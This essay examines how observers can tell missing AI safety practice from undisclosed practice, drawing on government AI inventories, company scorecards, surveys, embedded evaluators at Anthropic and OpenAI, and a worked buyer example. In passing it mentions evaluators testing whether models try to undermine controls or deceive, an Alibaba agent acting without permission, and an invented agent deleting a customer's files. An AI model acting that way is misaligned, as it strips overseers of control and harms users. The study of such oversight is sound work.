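Since an executive order in December 2020, the United States has asked most federal agencies to publish yearly inventories of their AI uses. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies do not have to take part, so observers can learn nothing from their absence. Stanford researchers found in 2022 that roughly half or more of the agencies that were supposed to publish an inventory had not done so.

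The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, asked 23 of them directly about their use of AI. In December 2023 it reported that 20 had described about 1,200 current and planned uses. The consolidated public inventory for that year listed about 700. The totals aren't directly comparable, because many of the uses reported to the investigators were only plans, but the investigators also found incomplete or inaccurate information in 15 of the 20 agencies' inventories.

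Inventories can also include tools that are not AI. In 2024 the same office found that one of the two AI uses the Department of Homeland Security had listed for cybersecurity was not AI. The government-wide total rose to more than 1,700 reported uses that year. Agencies were adopting AI quickly, but they were also under more pressure to report it, so the rise doesn't show how much their use had grown. Some of the new entries may have been old tools that readers of earlier inventories would have assumed did not exist.

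### A missing record and a missing policy

A record of use shows the public that an agency has a tool, but not what rules the agency follows in testing and controlling it. The Pentagon has published a policy on autonomous weapons but withholds most information about which weapons the policy covers. A civilian agency can publish an inventory of its AI uses without having a safety policy of its own.

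That second gap is often harmless, because central government may already have set the rules. In April 2025, for example, the White House budget office told American agencies to follow minimum practices for AI with a high impact on the public, including testing it before use and assessing its likely effects. An agency can follow those instructions without writing its own policy. An observer who finds no agency policy should check the government-wide rules before becoming suspicious.

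A missing record can hide a safety practice as well as a tool, as happened at Britain's Department for Work and Pensions. The department used machine learning to help find fraud in applications for advance payments of Universal Credit, a welfare benefit. In 2024 the tool had no entry in the public register. The Public Law Project obtained a February 2024 internal assessment through an information request, and the Guardian reported the assessment's findings that December.

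The department had tested the tool for fairness and found that it selected people for investigation at different rates depending on their age, disability, marital status and nationality. It continued to use the tool, and officials said that a human always made the final decision on a payment. The missing record did not mean that nobody was checking the tool.

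## How observers can tell missing practice from private practice

Anyone who rates organisations from public documents has to decide what mark to give when they find nothing. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, for example, had tested its fraud tool, but an assessor who relied on the public register in 2024 would have given it no credit for doing so.

### Two ways to score silence

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on eight voluntary AI safety commitments, which 15 of them made in 2023 and Apple made in 2024. They split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. A company got 1 if its own publications up to the end of 2024 showed that it met the indicator, and 0 if those publications contained no evidence or too little. Wang and colleagues did not use leaks or press reports.

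The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. Companies did worst on protecting their model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of them got 0. (The paper's detailed scores give Palantir full marks on this commitment instead of 0, which would raise the average to 23% and leave ten zeros.)

Wang and colleagues warn that a company may keep its commitments without publishing evidence of it. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report publicly. A company may also have security reasons for not describing how it guards its model weights, or may lack the authority to release information it has shared with a government. The researchers scored public evidence anyway because the commitments were high-profile public promises and the companies had spoken in favour of transparency. Each company could also raise its score by publishing more. At least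 one company had met each indicator on protecting weights, which suggested to the researchers that the others could say more without weakening their security.

This is a good defence of the scores as a measure of accountability, but a zero still isn't evidence that a company leaves its weights unguarded. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero for protecting weights, and leaving them out raises the average from 17% to 53%. Some of the 16 largely don't develop models, so they have few weights to protect. By contrast, companies that made no audio or images got full marks for watermarking, which helped raise that average to 92%.

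Eight companies scored 0 on whether they reward outsiders who report flaws in their AI systems. These zeros are more worrying than some others because a company has no security reason to hide such a scheme, which works only if outsiders know about it. But a zero can still be ambiguous. Salesforce had a reward scheme and scored 0 because it didn't specify that the scheme covered its AI systems.

The Future of Life Institute handles the problem differently in its 2026 index. It admits that because companies control what they disclose, it is difficult to tell poor transparency from poor practice. It therefore leaves out some practices that companies rarely reveal, including spending on protecting model weights. A company that doesn't disclose this spending loses marks only under the first method. The index's approach is fairer to a careful but private company, but it gives companies no reason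 to disclose more.

An assessor could avoid both problems by using the marks "yes", "no" and "no evidence found". Readers could then decide how suspicious to be of the third.

### Asking directly

Five of the nine companies answered the Future of Life Institute's 2026 survey. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblowing policy, but Meta and Google DeepMind shared details of theirs through the survey or had published related material, such as a harassment policy with an anonymous hotline. An assessor who searched only for published whistleblowing policies would have missed this information.

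The survey in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) lets a company state plainly that it has no framework, or that it commissioned no outside tests before releasing its model.

A refusal to answer rules out some innocent explanations for a missing document. The company can no longer say that nobody was interested or that writing a policy was too much work, since it had only to fill in a form. How much the refusal adds depends on how often careful companies that publish nothing would answer. Take the open commercial developer from earlier, whose missing policy raised an observer's suspicion to 52%. If 80% of careful but silent developers would answer a survey and 40% of careless ones would, a refusal raises the suspicion to 76%. If only 50% of the careful ones would answer, it rises only to 56%. (These rates are invented.)

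The lower figure may be more accurate for broad surveys. Four of the five companies with a published framework answered the institute, compared with one of the four without. A general habit of saying little could explain both the lack of a published framework and the failure to answer, so an observer shouldn't count them as independent evidence.

Companies can also give false answers. The institute can't verify what they tell it and has to assume that official reports are truthful. Narrow questions, such as who tested this model's hacking ability and on what date, are safer because a false answer would be easier to expose. Unflattering answers are also more credible. For example, OpenAI disclosed that outside testing of its model finished only after the model had been broadly used inside the company for some period, which it had no obvious reason to invent.

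### How sure an observer needs to be

Observers often have to act before they know the answer. Let p be the probability that the practice is absent, A the cost of wrongly assuming that it is absent, and B the cost of wrongly assuming that it is present. Acting as if the practice is absent has an expected cost of (1 − p)A, and acting as if it is present has an expected cost of pB. The first is cheaper when

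p > A / (A + B)

Suppose a regulator, a buyer and a rival state all think there is a 30% chance that a developer doesn't test its models for severe risks. The costs below are invented.

| Decision | A | B | Threshold | What the observer does at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator: open an inquiry? | 1 | 9 | 10% | Opens one |
| Buyer: reject the product? | 4 | 6 | 40% | Buys it |
| Rival state: speed up its own programme? | 8 | 2 | 80% | Keeps to its planned pace |

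The regulator should act on a modest suspicion, because an unnecessary inquiry wastes a few weeks of staff time, while a missed one could end in a serious accident. The rival state has more to lose from wrongly suspecting a careful developer, because it could start a race with that developer. All three observers can therefore be right to respond differently, even if they agree completely about the developer.

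How sure an observer needs to be that a practice is missing depends on the decision. A regulator for whom a 10% probability is enough in one decision should require a far higher one before imposing a fine, because fining a careful company is a serious mistake.

Under this rule, the buyer has more reason than the rival state to look for more evidence, because it is closer to its threshold. If a careless developer were twice as likely as a careful one to refuse, a refusal would raise the buyer's belief that the developer is careless to 46% and change its decision. The rival state would need evidence more than nine times as likely from a careless developer as from a careful one.

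### Confidential filings and contracts

Fear of thieves or competitors is a developer's best excuse for not publishing its safety documents, but it doesn't stop the developer from showing them to a regulator in private. Refusing to do even that is much harder to excuse. *Trust but Verify*, by Scott Singer and colleagues, describes how California's law lets companies design their own safety practices but gives government bodies the power to check their claims.

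The public learns at most that a filing exists, and has to trust that officials read it, understood it and would object to a bad one. Singer and colleagues add that California will need to strengthen its system for evaluating models, so a filing there shouldn't yet count as a full check.

A buyer can also ask to see a developer's test results under a confidentiality agreement, or require testing in the contract. A developer that signs has to pay if it breaks its promise, so the promise is stronger evidence than a claim in a sales brochure. But a small customer may lack the power to demand such terms, and a large one usually can't tell anyone else what it saw.

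### Evaluators with inside access

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to what employees have. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised the same. With that access, evaluators can look for a practice directly instead of inferring it from what a company publishes.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started work. The company said it couldn't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive. Evaluators would see that material and publish their reasoned conclusions. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives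 Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that the company can still require them to remove certain sensitive findings.

METR had earlier used private material from Anthropic for its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examined an Anthropic risk report from February 2026. The reviewers drew on five passages missing from the report's public version, a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions.

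A later report shows what private access can add. Anthropic reported publicly in August that AI had sped up its research substantially, but by less than a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one indicator in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public statement may well have been true, but readers could not have learned from it how close the speedup was to a factor of two.

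METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was the first result from inside the company. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose this loss, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know where evidence is missing, but they have to trust METR about what it shows.

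OpenAI has given its evaluators less access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the four groups involved. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months to find out whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the tests OpenAI uses to detect problems such as deception. Transluce will see a few models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and is taking no payment. Transluce calls this access "not comparable" to an employee's.

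In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four groups in the programme seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must bring OpenAI in before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the programme and the choice of evaluators but judged that the programme fell short of Altman's promise.

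For an observer trying to interpret silence, the most useful terms are the ones that let evaluators report a refusal:

- Transluce can ask for more access at any time and will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI declined and how that affected its conclusions.
- Apollo can't publish what it learns in conversation with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. But if OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

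Refusals like these are much better evidence than a missing policy, because the evaluator knows what to ask for and OpenAI has to decide on each request. Observers won't be able to infer anything from other omissions in the reports. Transluce has agreed not to publish results about internal-only models, so its report will omit them whether or not it finds a serious problem.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too close to the company, has too few staff and depends on access that Anthropic can withdraw. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges points out that an accountant with such ties would probably have to step aside. This is a fair objection to treating METR as a regulator. But Gyges wrote in September, before METR reported how much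 evidence Anthropic had removed, and an evaluator anxious to please would have played that down.

Even a friendly evaluator with limited access can usually confirm that a practice exists, since it can read the test results and talk to the people who run the tests. Judging whether the practice is good enough is harder, and readers should want a more independent evaluator for that. Evaluators working with Anthropic and OpenAI, which already publish frameworks, also learn nothing about the developers that worry observers most, which are those that publish none.

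### Staff who speak out

Employees know whether the tests in a policy take place, and they can reveal things no outsider would think to ask about. The Soviet biological weapons programme came to light largely through one defector, after years of false declarations. But an employee may know only one team's work, and may have a grievance. Employees also rarely go public to say that their employer's testing is thorough, so their accounts are more useful for exposing missing practice than for confirming private practice.

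Silence from staff is mildly reassuring only where they are free to speak. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers criticised Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, and found that the records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Alibaba also didn't match their whistleblowing policies. The reviewers disagreed about DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral. Some found little to evaluate, while others gave weight to the absence of reported retaliation. The first group was probably right to be more cautious, because employees with no safe way to complain may never do so.

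### What a company does after an incident

An accident forces a company to reveal some of its unpublished safety practices. If it can explain within days what its model did, it must already have been keeping records, and if it can switch the model off quickly, it must already have had a way to do so. When an Alibaba AI agent acted without permission, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers said the company had "properly addressed it", although Alibaba had no published safety framework.

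What a company sets up after an incident is weaker evidence of its earlier practice. Altman's promise of outside evaluators followed the attack on Hugging Face, so it shows how OpenAI responded to public alarm but not what it was doing before. Incidents are also rare, and companies may keep small ones quiet. An observer who waits for an incident may not learn whether a company had safety practices until after the harm has happened.

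### Questions to ask about any missing policy

Suppose a hospital group wants to buy an AI agent that writes and runs code. The seller, Quillmere, has 150 employees and no published safety policy. The buyers initially think there is a 20% chance that Quillmere lacks the practice they care about. The company and all the probabilities are invented.

1. Which practice is in doubt? The buyers want to know whether Quillmere tests each new version for the ability to break into computer systems. They set aside its ethics, its hiring and whether it is "responsible".

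2. Does the company have a system that needs this practice? Quillmere's agent runs code without supervision, so it does. If the product only transcribed speech, the buyers could stop here.

3. Could the document be public after all? The buyers search the company's website, its product manuals and its research papers, in both languages that Quillmere uses. They find a page of principles that doesn't mention testing.

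4. Did the company promise to publish, or does a law require it to? Quillmere never signed the Seoul commitments, and its revenue is far below California's threshold. It hasn't broken a promise or a law.

5. How often would a careful company of this kind leave a document that the buyers could find, and how often would a careless one? They estimate 40% and 10%. Finding nothing is therefore 1.5 times as likely from a careless company, and their suspicion rises to 27%.

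6. Has anyone asked directly? The buyers ask who tested the current version and when. Quillmere replies that it never discusses security, and it also turns down an offer to answer in confidence. The buyers think a careful company that publishes nothing would refuse that offer 20% of the time and a careless one 60% of the time. Their suspicion rises to 53%.

7. Has anyone with inside knowledge described the practice? A former engineer has mentioned in a public talk that a small team ran hacking tests on the previous version. The buyers judge that they would be 2.5 times as likely to come across such a remark if the company still ran the tests. Their suspicion falls to 31%.

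8. How did the company behave when something went wrong? In the spring, Quillmere's agent deleted a customer's files. The company told its customers within two days and explained which check had failed. This wasn't a hacking incident, so the buyers count the response as only 1.5 times as likely from a company that tests for hacking. Their suspicion falls to 23%.

9. What does the observer have to decide, and how costly is each mistake? The hospital's costs are those of the buyer in the table, so it should reject the product only if its suspicion is above 40%. At 23% it can go ahead.

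10. Can the observer make the company commit itself before acting? The buyers add a clause that requires Quillmere to test every new version for hacking ability and to show them the results. They expect 90% of companies that already run such tests to sign, and 50% of those that don't. If Quillmere refuses, their suspicion jumps to 60% and they should walk away. It signs, and their suspicion falls to 14%.

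The hospital buys the agent. A regulator with the same evidence and a threshold of 10% should still open an inquiry.
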